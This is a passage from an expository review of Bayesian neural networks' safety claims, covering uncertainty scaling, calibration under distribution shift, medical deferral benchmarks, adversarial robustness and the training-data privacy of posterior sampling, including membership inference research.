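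Some sceptics think large datasets will make the question unimportant, because epistemic uncertainty should disappear with enough data. Rosso and colleagues tested this by measuring how epistemic uncertainty changes with the number of training examples, N. They estimated it for image classifiers and a small language model trained on arithmetic, using dropout, deep ensembles, MCMC and other methods. In most cases the estimated uncertainty roughly followed a power law, N^γ, with a negative exponent γ.

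In simple statistical models, where the data can determine every parameter, epistemic uncertainty falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the size of the dataset, so ten times as much data reduces it to a tenth. If it fell in proportion to N^(−0.3), ten times as much data would only halve it, and reducing it to a tenth would take more than 2,000 times as much. Rosso and colleagues conclude that even large datasets usually leave a meaningful amount of epistemic uncertainty.

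The evidence for particular exponents is limited. Some of the CIFAR-10 experiments used 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the training images, which is only a fourfold range, and many curves look like a power law over a range that small. A toy problem with up to a million points supports the idea better, since results from a few thousand points predicted the rest well. But the exponents varied unpredictably with the network and its training, and with an optimiser that seeks flat regions of the loss, the estimate rose as the data increased.

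The study measured each method's uncertainty estimates, which can have little to do with a lack of data. A nonzero estimate therefore doesn't prove that Bayesian averaging would improve predictions or decisions. When Rosso and colleagues applied a Laplace approximation to adapters for Phi-2, a language model from Microsoft, the uncertainty stayed flat however many fine-tuning examples they used. They attribute this to the huge amount of pretraining data. The flat uncertainty also fits the fact that an adapter's posterior leaves out uncertainty about the pretrained weights.

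Larger models make the estimates even harder to interpret. Rosso and colleagues found that, for image classifiers with 12 to 60 million weights, epistemic uncertainty rose with model size under IVON and stayed about flat under dropout. For vision transformers, it fell slightly.

Kirsch offers a possible explanation for falling estimates of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose half of all trained networks give an image a 90% probability of class A and the other half give it 10%. By the entropy measure, the epistemic uncertainty is 0.368 nats. Now suppose each member of the ensemble is itself the average of two such networks. Half the members then predict 50%, and the epistemic uncertainty falls to 0.184 nats. If each member averages a very large number of networks, they all predict 50% and the epistemic uncertainty is zero. The total uncertainty is 0.693 nats throughout, but all of it is now classified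 as aleatoric, even though there is no new information about the image.

Kirsch confirmed this with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Grouping them into larger sub-ensembles reduced the measured epistemic uncertainty on photographs of house numbers and made that measure slightly worse at identifying the photographs as unfamiliar. A more speculative suggestion is that one wide network behaves like an average of many smaller ones, so ensembles of large networks lose disagreement in the same way. In tests on handwritten digits, epistemic uncertainty fell as networks became wider, while accuracy stayed about the same. But detection of unfamiliar images improved slightly, so lower uncertainty values aren't necessarily less informative.

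As further evidence, Kirsch extracted ten varied sub-networks from a single wide network and recovered most of the missing disagreement. But the recovered ensemble was less effective for detecting unfamiliar images than the original network's plain entropy. Similar attempts with large pretrained image classifiers gave mixed results, and Kirsch acknowledges that other mechanisms could explain the collapse.

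The collapse affects deep ensembles as well as explicitly Bayesian methods, so it doesn't favour either approach. But it makes reusing a threshold across models risky. If a hospital defers cases with an epistemic uncertainty above 0.2 nats and then upgrades to a larger model, the rule might defer far fewer cases even if the new model is no more accurate. The hospital would have to set the threshold again on held-out cases.

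## Evidence on unfamiliar data, deferral and adversarial attack

A threshold set on held-out cases works only while new cases resemble them. The safety argument for Bayesian methods matters most when new cases differ, as with corrupted images, patients from another country, or inputs deliberately altered to cause an error.

In an early large comparison in 2019, Ovadia and colleagues trained image classifiers on clean pictures from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They then tested them on 80 corrupted versions of the test sets, with 16 kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, at five strengths. The table gives the median calibration error across these versions and the upper quartile, the error that a quarter of the versions exceeded. Dropout, which averages predictions made with random units switched off, is a rough form of variational inference.

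| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Variational last layer | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

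Uncertainty estimates got worse for every method as the corruption got stronger. The ensemble held up best, and most of its advantage came from the first five members. Doubling the filters in a single network did not have the same effect. A variational last layer did about as badly as the ordinary network, which is evidence against the hybrids that need the least computation. Variational inference through more of the network did best on shifted handwritten digits, but the team found it hard to get working on ImageNet. In a separate test on advertising data, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score under shift than no correction at all.

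These results support averaging several networks more than they support Bayesian inference itself. Dropout was only slightly better calibrated than temperature scaling on badly corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Researchers still dispute whether ensembles are Bayesian.

### When a better posterior predicts worse

In the large sampling study described earlier, the most carefully sampled posterior did worst on corrupted images. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues investigated why in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021). They compared networks sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with a point estimate from ordinary regularised training. On clean CIFAR-10 images, a 20-layer Bayesian network was over five percentage points more accurate than the point estimate. On the most heavily pixelated images, it classified 44% correctly, compared with 69% for the point estimate.

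Smaller networks behaved similarly. One Bayesian network trained on handwritten digits did no better than random guessing on test images with added fog or brightness, while an ensemble of ten ordinary networks stayed above 90% accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, a Bayesian convolutional network trained on the same digits was nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than the point estimate. Lowering the temperature of the posterior to 0.01 helped with some kinds of noise but hurt performance on other corruptions.

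Izmailov and colleagues trace much of the damage to pixels that never vary. In the handwritten digits, the corner pixels are black, with a value of 0, in every training image. The network multiplies each pixel by a weight, so the result for a corner pixel is always 0 and the training data give no information about its weight. If the prior treats the weights as independent, that weight's posterior is the same as its prior, and each sampled network has a random value for it. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights instead pushes the weight to zero.

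Suppose a unit in the first layer receives input from 100 such pixels, and the prior standard deviation of each weight is 0.5. The pixels add nothing on clean images. If a corruption raises each of them to 0.4, their combined contribution in the sampled networks has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5² × 0.4²) = 2, which is as large as the signal when the rest of the image gives the unit an input of 2. Their contribution in the point estimate is still zero.

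The error remains after averaging over many sampled networks because the units are non-linear. If a ReLU unit's input should be 0 but varies with a standard deviation of 2, the negative values become 0 and the positive ones remain, so the unit's average output is about 0.8. In a model linear in its weights, positive and negative errors would cancel, and the average prediction would match the point estimate.

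The problem extends beyond black pixels to any fixed linear relation between inputs. If two neighbouring pixels are always equal in training, the data constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference between them. When noise makes the pixels differ, that unconstrained difference in weights affects the output. This explains why noise hurt the Bayesian networks much more than rotating or shifting the image, which mostly preserves such relations. It also explains why rougher methods did better. Ensembles consist of point estimates, and SWAG and dropout stay close to ordinary training, so all three tend to keep the unneeded weights small.

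With very little training data, more combinations of inputs happen to be constant, and Izmailov and colleagues found that Bayesian networks could do worse than the point estimate in this case too. Supporters usually expect Bayesian methods to help most on small datasets.

### Repairing the prior

Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that gives first-layer weights little freedom in directions where the training images don't vary:

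p(w) = N(0, αΣ + εI)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, α sets the overall scale, and ε is a small constant. For a pixel that is always 0, the prior variance is only ε. With ε = 0.0001, the random contribution in the example above has a standard deviation of 0.04 instead of 2.

The new prior made the Bayesian networks competitive with ensembles on many of the corruptions, with the largest gains on noise. But the Bayesian average still did worse than the point estimate on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, and a convolutional network trained on digits needed another prior, which limits the sum of the weights. Units deeper in the network can also be inactive throughout training, and a prior on the first layer does not constrain the weights attached to them. Sampling takes so much computation that the team could only test small networks.

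The repair also creates a safety risk. In the earlier example, the input b was always 0 in training, so the data did not constrain its weight, and this made the Bayesian prediction suitably uncertain when b was 50. A prior that shrinks this weight makes the network ignore b and stay confident, which is appropriate only if b is noise rather than a sign of an unfamiliar situation. The training data contain no evidence about which it is, so someone has to decide which kinds of change the model should ignore.

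### Inputs unlike anything in training

A Bayesian classifier can be confident far from its training data. Suppose it has a single weight w and gives class A a probability of σ(wx), where σ converts the score wx into a probability. After training on inputs between −3 and 3, the posterior for w has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.3. At x = 100, the score therefore has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 30. That spread is a hundred times wider than at x = 1, but virtually all plausible values of w still give a large positive score, so the averaged confidence is close to 100%. The model assumes that the same rule applies at every x, and averaging over w doesn't account for the possibility that this assumption is wrong.

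Experiments show the same overconfidence. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits, then tested them on pictures from a quite different dataset. Most methods, including some approximate Bayesian ones, were confidently wrong. They also trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria, then tested them with sequences from 60 unknown classes mixed in. Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of the predictions they made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

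No method is consistently best in more recent comparisons. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) varied the width and depth of Bayesian networks and tested them under distribution shift. The same model performed very differently depending on the inference algorithm. Among the language-model adapters described earlier, some Bayesian methods were slightly better calibrated than temperature scaling on unfamiliar subjects, and one was worse. Knowing that a network is Bayesian is therefore not enough to predict how it will behave on unfamiliar inputs.

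### Deferral in eye screening

For deferral, the uncertainty only has to be higher on the cases the model gets wrong. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) tested this on a realistic medical problem in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*. Diabetic retinopathy is an eye disease that can cause blindness. The models had to decide from a photograph of the retina whether a patient's disease was at least moderate, the level at which guidelines recommend seeing a specialist.

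All the models used ResNet-50 and were trained on 35,126 American images. The team tested them on 42,670 images from the same source and on 2,929 images from India, which came from different equipment and were noisier. In each test, they removed the most uncertain cases, as if referring them to a doctor, and measured accuracy on the rest. The table gives accuracy with no referral and with half the cases referred. The "errors caught" columns, calculated from these accuracies, give the share of the model's errors in the referred half, which would be 50% if cases were chosen at random.

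| Method | US, no referral | US, half referred | US, errors caught | India, no referral | India, half referred | India, errors caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 88.6% | 95.9% | 82% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 55% |
| Variational inference | 85.7% | 94.5% | 81% | 84.1% | 92.1% | 75% |
| Dropout | 90.9% | 97.4% | 86% | 86.8% | 88.1% | 55% |
| Ensemble of three ordinary networks | 90.3% | 97.2% | 86% | 87.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
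| Ensemble of three variational networks | 87.8% | 95.4% | 81% | 87.0% | 93.7% | 76% |

On the American images, deferral worked well for all these methods, including the ordinary network. Dropout and the ordinary ensemble caught slightly more errors, but much of their advantage after deferral came from being more accurate to begin with.

The methods ranked differently on the Indian images. Dropout, the best single network on the American images, caught barely more errors than random referral would have. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy of these methods before referral in both countries, yet its uncertainty was among the most useful in India. With the ordinary network, referring 70% of the Indian patients left an accuracy of 85.4% on the rest, lower than with no referral. A clinic that had chosen its method from the American results would probably have chosen badly for India.

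Most models' uncertainty estimates became less useful on the Indian images, even though the models separated sick patients from healthy ones better there than on the American images. The usual test of a screening system would not have revealed this problem. Britain's National Health Service requires a system to correctly identify at least 85% of diseased eyes and at least 80% of healthy ones. Only the dropout models met this standard on the American images, but nearly every model met it on the Indian ones.

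Band and colleagues also trained models on images with no more than moderate disease and tested them on severe cases. Dropout reached 100% accuracy after referring about half of the severe cases, while the ordinary network needed to refer nearly 20 percentage points more. Variational inference, which had done so well in India, gave low uncertainty to many of the severe cases it missed, so a deferral rule would not send those patients to a doctor.

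This benchmark partly supports the safety argument. Some approximate Bayesian methods clearly beat an ordinary network under some shifts, but none did so under all of them, and small ensembles were often competitive. The results are several years old and use five weight samples per network, so newer methods might do better.

### Results from a single run

Small differences in score between methods can also come from chance. Training starts from random weights and often uses a random selection of data, so repeating an experiment gives a different score. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *A Tale of Two Variances*. They trained four kinds of model on six regression datasets, using between 10 and 2,000 training examples, and repeated every combination 50 times with a new training set. They scored each model by comparing its whole predicted distribution with the actual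 outcome.

The worst case was an ordinary network predicting bicycle rentals in Seoul. A single run came within 10% of the 50-run average only 5.9% of the time, and its typical error was 93.6% of that average. On data from a robot arm, the corresponding figures were 14.0% and 40.4%. More training data did not always reduce the variation between runs, which peaked at an intermediate training size on several datasets.

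The peaks mostly affected ordinary networks and deep ensembles. Dropout and variational inference usually became steadily more stable as data increased, although variational inference had two extreme spikes on a protein dataset. The unstable models learned to output a noise level with each prediction, and a modified loss for this task greatly reduced the instability. It may therefore come from how those models learn noise rather than from the lack of a posterior.

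The study covers small regression problems, so its percentages don't apply to image classifiers or shifted data. But it shows that a published ranking based on one run may reverse when someone repeats the experiment. Band and colleagues averaged over six runs, and most of the gaps in the Indian results are larger than the variation they report. The choice of datasets can also mislead. *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019), which preceded their benchmark, warned that relying on a popular collection of small datasets could badly distort the field by favouring methods that don't suit large applications.

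### Adversarial attack

Corruption and new equipment alter the input unintentionally, but an attacker searches for the change that does the most harm. Many attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows how to alter each pixel slightly to increase the network's error fastest. The altered image can look unchanged to a person.

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, proved that Bayesian averaging removes this gradient under ideal conditions. The proof assumes unlimited data, a very large network, a prior that favours no particular solution, and images that occupy only a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. It has three steps:

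1. With unlimited data, every network in the posterior fits the real images perfectly, so moving along the surface doesn't change the loss. Any gradient must point away from the surface.
2. For each network, another one exists that gives the same predictions on the surface but has the opposite gradient.
3. Both fit the data equally well and have the same posterior probability, so their gradients cancel in the average.

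A simplified case shows the limits of this cancellation. Suppose that a network gives class A a probability of σ(2 + ub), that b is 0 for all real inputs, and that u is equally likely to be 1 or −1. At b = 0 the probability is 88%. Raising b increases the probability in one network and lowers it in the other, so their gradients cancel and the average gives the attacker no direction. But moving b to 3 or −3 lowers the averaged probability to 63%. A harmful change therefore exists near the starting point even though the gradient there is zero, and an attacker can find it by changing b slightly in either direction and recomputing the gradient.

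*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) extended the theory by proving that the gradients cancel even when every sampled network is vulnerable on its own. Carbone and colleagues acknowledged that the ideal conditions never hold exactly, that nobody can measure how close a real network comes to them, and that they had not tested attacks that work without gradients.

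Their experiments seemed to confirm the theory. A network sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo still classified 97% of handwritten digits correctly after a repeated gradient attack, while random changes of the same size reduced its accuracy to 85%. The researchers took this as evidence that the gradients had vanished. But an attack may also do less damage than random noise because it isn't working properly.

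Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the code and confirmed this. The software converted scores to probabilities twice, and very large scores caused numerical errors that set many gradients to zero. It also averaged the networks' gradients instead of attacking their averaged prediction. The two approaches agree when all the networks predict the same thing, as in the theorem, but not in practice. After the corrections, accuracy under the repeated attack fell from the reported 97% to 2% for the network sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and from 94% to less than 0.1% for one trained by variational inference. Feng and colleagues don't dispute the theorem, only its relevance to real networks.

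They then trained their own Bayesian networks with four inference methods. On CIFAR-10, the repeated attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 93.5% to 4.7%. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 5.3% with variational inference, and from 94.1% to 4.2% with dropout. They also found no significant difference between Bayesian and ordinary networks when the alterations to the images were smaller. The attacker in these tests had full access to the model and its posterior, which is a demanding standard but the usual one for claims of robustness.

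A Bayesian network could still be safe if it became uncertain about the altered images and deferred them. Feng and colleagues tested this by mixing equal numbers of clean and altered images, removing the most uncertain ones in stages, and averaging the accuracy on the rest. If the network misclassifies every altered image and classifies every clean one correctly, a perfect ranking by uncertainty scores about 85%, a random one 50%, and a reversed one about 15%. On CIFAR-10, the three Bayesian methods scored between 20% and 23%, even though the attack was designed only to cause errors, not to lower uncertainty. The networks were more confident about the altered images than about the clean ones, so a deferral rule would have sent doctors the clean images and accepted the altered ones.

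Hamiltonian Monte Carlo held up somewhat better. On handwritten digits it scored 60% even when the attack also targeted its uncertainty, compared with 18% to 27% for the other methods. On pictures of clothing it scored 41%, worse than random. Attackers could also disguise unfamiliar inputs. Without an attack, the Bayesian networks trained on CIFAR-10 separated its images from house numbers fairly well, scoring 78% to 81%. After slight changes to the house numbers, they all scored about 15%, the worst possible result.

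This is strong evidence against the claim that Bayesian networks are inherently robust, because one working attack is enough to refute it. The claim still appears in a table in *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification*, published a year later, which lists Bayesian networks as less sensitive to adversarial attacks than ordinary networks.

### Building in robustness

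Other recent work accepts that robustness has to come from deliberate training. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, write that robustness is "not guaranteed" for Bayesian models and treat the attacker as another source of uncertainty. Their training method replaces the usual likelihood of a label with its average over possible attacks:

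p(y | x, θ) = E[p(y | x′, θ)]

Here x′ is an altered version of x, drawn from a probability distribution that describes what an attacker might do. Weight settings have high posterior probability only if they also classify altered inputs correctly. If the distribution contains a single worst-case attack and training keeps one weight setting, the method becomes standard adversarial training, in which developers train an ordinary network on attacked examples. According to Arce and colleagues, using a range of attacks can also protect against kinds of attack not used in training.

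They also describe a defence that leaves training unchanged and tries to infer the original input from the altered one. Its simplest form must store the whole training set and compare every new input with it, which takes too much memory and computation for large systems.

Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, likewise built resistance to attack into the posterior. Their posterior was more robust than the ordinary Bayesian one on real and synthetic data, and its error under attack has a mathematical bound. The bound covers linear regression, which is far simpler than a deep network.

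The choice of prior can also affect how well a network withstands attack. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) compared several priors on a breast cancer dataset by attacking each of 100 sampled networks. The share of unsafe outcomes was largest with the usual Gaussian prior and smallest with a prior that pushes most weights towards zero. But the attack used only a single step, and Feng and colleagues had found that networks that partly withstood single-step attacks failed almost completely against repeated ones.

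## Privacy of the training data

A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a given record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, proving that someone's record was in the training data would reveal their diagnosis. Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*, note that such a disclosure can breach the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

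*Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) links much of the leakage to overfitting. A model that has memorised its training examples is more accurate and more confident on them than on new ones, and an attacker can detect the difference.

Papamarkou and colleagues gave no argument for their claim about privacy. Bayesian inference and privacy are mathematically linked, but the link is hard to use in deep networks.

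### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person from a model's release, whatever attack they use. Let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

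The privacy loss ε limits the factor by which one record can change the probability of any output. The small number δ, often 10⁻⁵ or less, allows for rare exceptions. A procedure that always gives the same output for the same data can't meet this definition for any δ below 1 unless it ignores the data.

The definition directly limits membership inference. If S is the set of outputs that lead an attacker to conclude that a record was in the training data, the attacker's true positive rate is at most e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ. The table shows the limits when δ is 0 and the attacker mistakes 1% of non-members for members.

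| Privacy loss ε | Largest change in probability | Most members an attacker can identify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 7.4% |
| 10 | 22,000 times | no useful limit |

*How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, describes a privacy loss of up to 1 as strong protection and a loss of up to 10 as reasonable protection. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) says that when the loss is above 10, the guarantee is "vacuous" on its own. According to NIST, the US standards agency, large technology companies and the Census Bureau have used differential privacy successfully.

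Two rules about privacy loss matter for Bayesian methods. Calculations on a private output don't increase the loss unless they use the training data again, but losses from separate releases add up, which researchers call composition.

### One draw from the posterior

Differential privacy needs randomness, and sampling from a posterior is already random. *Bayesian Differential Privacy through Posterior Sampling* (Dimitrakakis, Nelson and colleagues, 2013) and *Privacy for Free* (Wang, Fienberg and Smola, 2015) proved that under certain conditions a single draw from the posterior is differentially private without added noise.

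Suppose that exchanging one record for another changes the log-likelihood by at most B at every weight setting θ. The proof has four steps:

1. The posterior density at θ is p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D).
2. Exchanging a record multiplies the likelihood p(D | θ) by a factor between e^(−B) and e^B. The prior doesn't depend on the data, so the numerator changes by the same factor.
3. The denominator p(D) is the average of the likelihood over the prior. Each value in that average changes by a factor of at most e^B, so the average does too.
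4. In the worst case, the numerator rises by a factor of e^B while the denominator falls by the same factor. The density therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(2B), and so does the probability of any set of weight settings.

One draw therefore has a privacy loss of at most 2B, with δ = 0. Wang and colleagues write 4B for the same result because their B limits the size of the log-likelihood itself, so an exchange can change it by up to 2B.

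A single draw from the posterior is less accurate than the best estimate. Wang and colleagues show that in simple models with plenty of data, its variance is twice that of the best estimator. They reduce the privacy loss by raising the posterior to a power below one, so that each record counts for less. A power of one quarter cuts the loss to a quarter but raises the variance to five times that of the best estimator. Cold posteriors often improve predictions, but they increase the privacy loss because each record counts for more. At a temperature of 0.1 each record counts ten times, so with B = 1 the limit on the privacy loss rises from 2 to 20.

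### Averaging competes with privacy

With B = 1, one draw has a privacy loss of up to 2. Under simple composition, an average over 30 draws has a loss of up to 60, so one record could change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 10²⁶. Experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) put common values between 0.001 and 20. With a limit of 60, the theorem no longer rules out that the model leaks someone's data, though it doesn't prove that the model does.

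In the trade-off that Dimitrakakis and colleagues describe, the limit on the privacy loss grows in proportion to the number of draws, N, while the error from using a finite sample shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. Quadrupling the number of draws therefore halves the error but also quadruples the limit on the privacy loss. Once the draws are made, using them to answer any number of questions causes no further privacy loss.

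Dividing a fixed privacy loss among more draws doesn't solve the problem. To keep the total loss at 2 with 30 draws, each draw must come from a posterior raised to the power 1/30. In the simple models covered by Wang and colleagues' formula, such draws have 30 times the usual posterior variance, so the average of 30 is only as accurate as one ordinary draw. Their spread also greatly overstates the uncertainty that remains given the data.

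A sharper composition rule helps when the privacy loss from each draw is small. With δ near 10⁻⁵, it reduces the limit on the total loss for 1,000 draws at 0.01 each from 10 to about 1.6. For 30 draws at 2 each, it gives a limit higher than the 60 obtained by simple addition.

With unlimited posterior draws, the average prediction is the exact predictive distribution, which has no sampling randomness. Suppose an attacker knows every training record except one and has two candidates for it. If one candidate would give a prediction of 0.675 and the other 0.671, the attacker can tell from the published prediction which is right. *Differential privacy guarantees of Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms* (Bertazzi, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds noise to an average over a long chain before releasing it. The noise restores privacy but makes the average less accurate.

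### Conditions that deep networks don't meet

B = 1 is a severe restriction for a classifier. The highest and lowest probabilities the network can give to a correct label could differ by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7, so with two classes every prediction would have to stay between 27% and 73%. Ordinary classifiers can give a label a probability arbitrarily close to zero, so their log-likelihood has no lower limit and B is infinite.

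As an extreme case, suppose a model estimates how common a disease is, and its prior allows a rate of exactly zero. A posterior draw of zero reveals that nobody in the data had the disease, because even one patient would have made that rate impossible.

A modeller can fix this by limiting the log-likelihood. Counting every probability below 1% as 1% gives B = ln 100, or about 4.6, and a privacy loss of up to 9.2 for one draw. That is barely within the guide's "reasonable" range, and a second draw would push the total above it.

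The proof also requires an exact draw from the posterior. *On the Theory and Practice of Privacy-Preserving Bayesian Data Analysis* (2016) points out that exact sampling is generally intractable, and that approximate samplers don't automatically provide the same privacy. Wang and colleagues show that an approximate draw keeps the same ε, but δ rises to (1 + e^ε) times the distance between its distribution and the posterior. With ε = 2, keeping δ at 10⁻⁵ requires a distance of about one millionth. Nobody can verify that a sampler is this close for a large network, and even the most careful Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chains explored different parts of the posterior.

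More computation can weaken privacy, because a sampler may converge to a posterior that isn't private. Bertazzi and colleagues prove that if the posterior fails to meet a given privacy level, a sampler that converges to it eventually fails to meet that level too, so a sampler that stays private must remain some distance from the posterior. They conclude that the modeller has to design a private posterior first. *Differentially Private Statistical Inference through β-Divergence One Posterior Sampling* (2023) does this by replacing the log-likelihood with a loss that guarantees the bound that privacy requires, but the result is no longer the standard Bayesian posterior.

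### Private Bayesian neural networks

In practice, private deep learning uses a modified training algorithm. At each step, it computes a gradient for each example, shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed length C, sums the results, and adds random noise in proportion to C. This limits any one person's influence on the model, and an accounting method tracks the total privacy loss over all steps.

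Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a sampling method that adds noise to ordinary training, looks almost the same as differentially private training. Wang and colleagues showed that its noise can be enough for privacy if the steps are small and the gradients have a known limit. Gradients in deep networks have no such limit, so the sampler has to shrink them too. *Differentially Private Bayesian Neural Networks on Accuracy, Privacy and Reliability* (Zhang, Bu and colleagues, 2021) proves that this private sampler is a special case of differentially private training with particular noise and step sizes.

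This equivalence avoids part of the conflict with averaging. The privacy accounting covers every weight setting along the chain, so averaging over them does not increase the privacy loss. But a longer chain has more steps to account for, and shrinking the gradients changes the distribution the chain samples from. The privacy comes from the shrinking and the noise, which non-Bayesian training can use equally well.

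The table gives results from Zhang, Bu and colleagues, who trained private networks on 60,000 handwritten digits with a privacy loss just under 1. The calibration errors are for networks with a Gaussian prior or, in ordinary training, the equivalent penalty on large weights.

| Method | Network | Accuracy without privacy | Accuracy with privacy | Calibration error with privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
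| Langevin sampling | Two-layer | 95% | 90% | 0.007 |
| Variational inference | Two-layer | 97% | 80% | 0.204 |
| Dropout | Two-layer | 98% | 78% | 0.008 |
| Ordinary training | Two-layer | 97% | 77% | 0.013 |
| Langevin sampling | Convolutional | 96% | 95% | 0.003 |
| Dropout | Convolutional | 97% | 77% | 0.001 |
| Ordinary training | Convolutional | 99% | 95% | 0.005 |

Langevin sampling lost the least accuracy on the two-layer network, but ordinary training matched it on the convolutional one. Because Langevin sampling is a special case of private ordinary training, better settings might have let ordinary training match it on the two-layer network too. Variational inference was badly calibrated and took 480 seconds per pass through the data, compared with about 10 for the other methods.

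The prior affected calibration more than the choice between sampling and ordinary training did. Without the prior, the calibration error on the two-layer network rose to 0.126 for Langevin sampling and 0.106 for ordinary training. These results show that a model can combine good accuracy, calibration and privacy on an easy task, but not that it needs Bayesian inference to do so.

In *DP-IVON-GRADSQ*, Jamoussi, Dridi and colleagues (2026) built a private version of the variational optimiser IVON. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was competitive with that of ordinary private training when the privacy guarantee was weak, and it had the best calibration under weak and medium guarantees. As the guarantee became stronger, its accuracy, log-likelihood and calibration deteriorated faster than those of the best ordinary method.

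The probable cause is the way the method estimates uncertainty. It squares the noisy gradient to estimate how sharply the loss curves, then subtracts the known variance of the privacy noise. Suppose C is 10, the batch has 128 images, and the noise added to the sum has a standard deviation of 10. The noise in each averaged gradient then has a variance of about 0.006. A true gradient of 0.01 has a square of only 0.0001, which is too small to detect against that noise. Jamoussi and colleagues suggest that many of these curvature estimates therefore end up at zero late in training, and the variances of the weights stop reflecting the data. As a result, the uncertainty estimates become unreliable when privacy is strongest.

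Private training is also difficult for large language models, Bayesian or not. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) reports that one has been trained privately with ε = 2, but that private models tend to be about five years behind non-private ones.

### Attacks on Bayesian networks

Without a privacy mechanism, a Bayesian neural network could leak more about its training data than an ordinary one. Its epistemic uncertainty should be low near the training data and high elsewhere, which could help an attacker infer what the network was trained on. In a Gaussian process without noise, for example, the variance is zero at every training point, so anyone who can see the variance can test whether a particular input was in the training data. However, Bayesian averaging can reduce overfitting, which should make membership harder to detect.

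In *Who's Afraid of Thomas Bayes?*, Galinkin (2021) tested which effect was stronger in two kinds of image classifier, trained on two datasets with and without dropout as a form of approximate Bayesian inference. The attacker trained a substitute model on similar data, then used its outputs on examples it had and hadn't seen to train a second classifier to recognise members of the training set. The table gives the attack's accuracy.

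| Target network | Dataset | Ordinary | With dropout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet-5 | Handwritten digits | 63.9% | 64.7% |
| ResNet-18 | Handwritten digits | 62.5% | 73.4% |
| LeNet-5 | CIFAR-10 | 58.9% | 66.9% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 72.1% | 77.2% |

On average, the attack's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 69.1% on the digits and from 65.5% to 72.0% on CIFAR-10. Galinkin concludes that users probably can't have both uncertainty estimates and privacy.

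That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. Dropout is only a rough approximation to Bayesian inference, and the study tested no other method. One of its four comparisons shows almost no difference, and it reports no variation between training runs. Galinkin also notes that earlier researchers had recommended dropout as a defence against membership inference. Still, the results count against assuming that a Bayesian network protects its training data by default.

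Galinkin suggests showing users only the most likely label and its probability, which gives an attacker less information. A deferral rule based on the chance of error would still work, but one based on epistemic uncertainty would have to run inside the system, hidden from the user.

### Attacks that use Bayesian methods

Bayesian methods can also help someone attack an ordinary network. High confidence on an easy record is weak evidence that the record was in the training data, because a model trained without it would also predict it confidently. Strong attacks therefore use several reference models trained on other data to estimate how much confidence to expect on each record if it was not in the training data.

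Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How does Bayesian Sampling help Membership Inference Attacks?*, reduce the computation by training only one reference model. They apply a Laplace approximation to its last layer, draw many sets of weights, and compute a confidence score for the record with each set. A statistical test then compares these scores with the target model's score. Suppose the target model's score is 6, and the scores from 100 draws have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.2. A non-member would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, so the attacker would call the record a member. If the mean were 6, the same target score would not be evidence of membership.

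On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the attack identified 35.75% of members with a false positive rate of 1%. LiRA, a leading earlier attack, identified 23.20% with eight reference models and eight times the training time. Another attack in the comparison, also with eight reference models, identified 27.35%. The improvement over the previous best is therefore about 31%, not the 54% that Liu and colleagues report, which is the improvement over LiRA.

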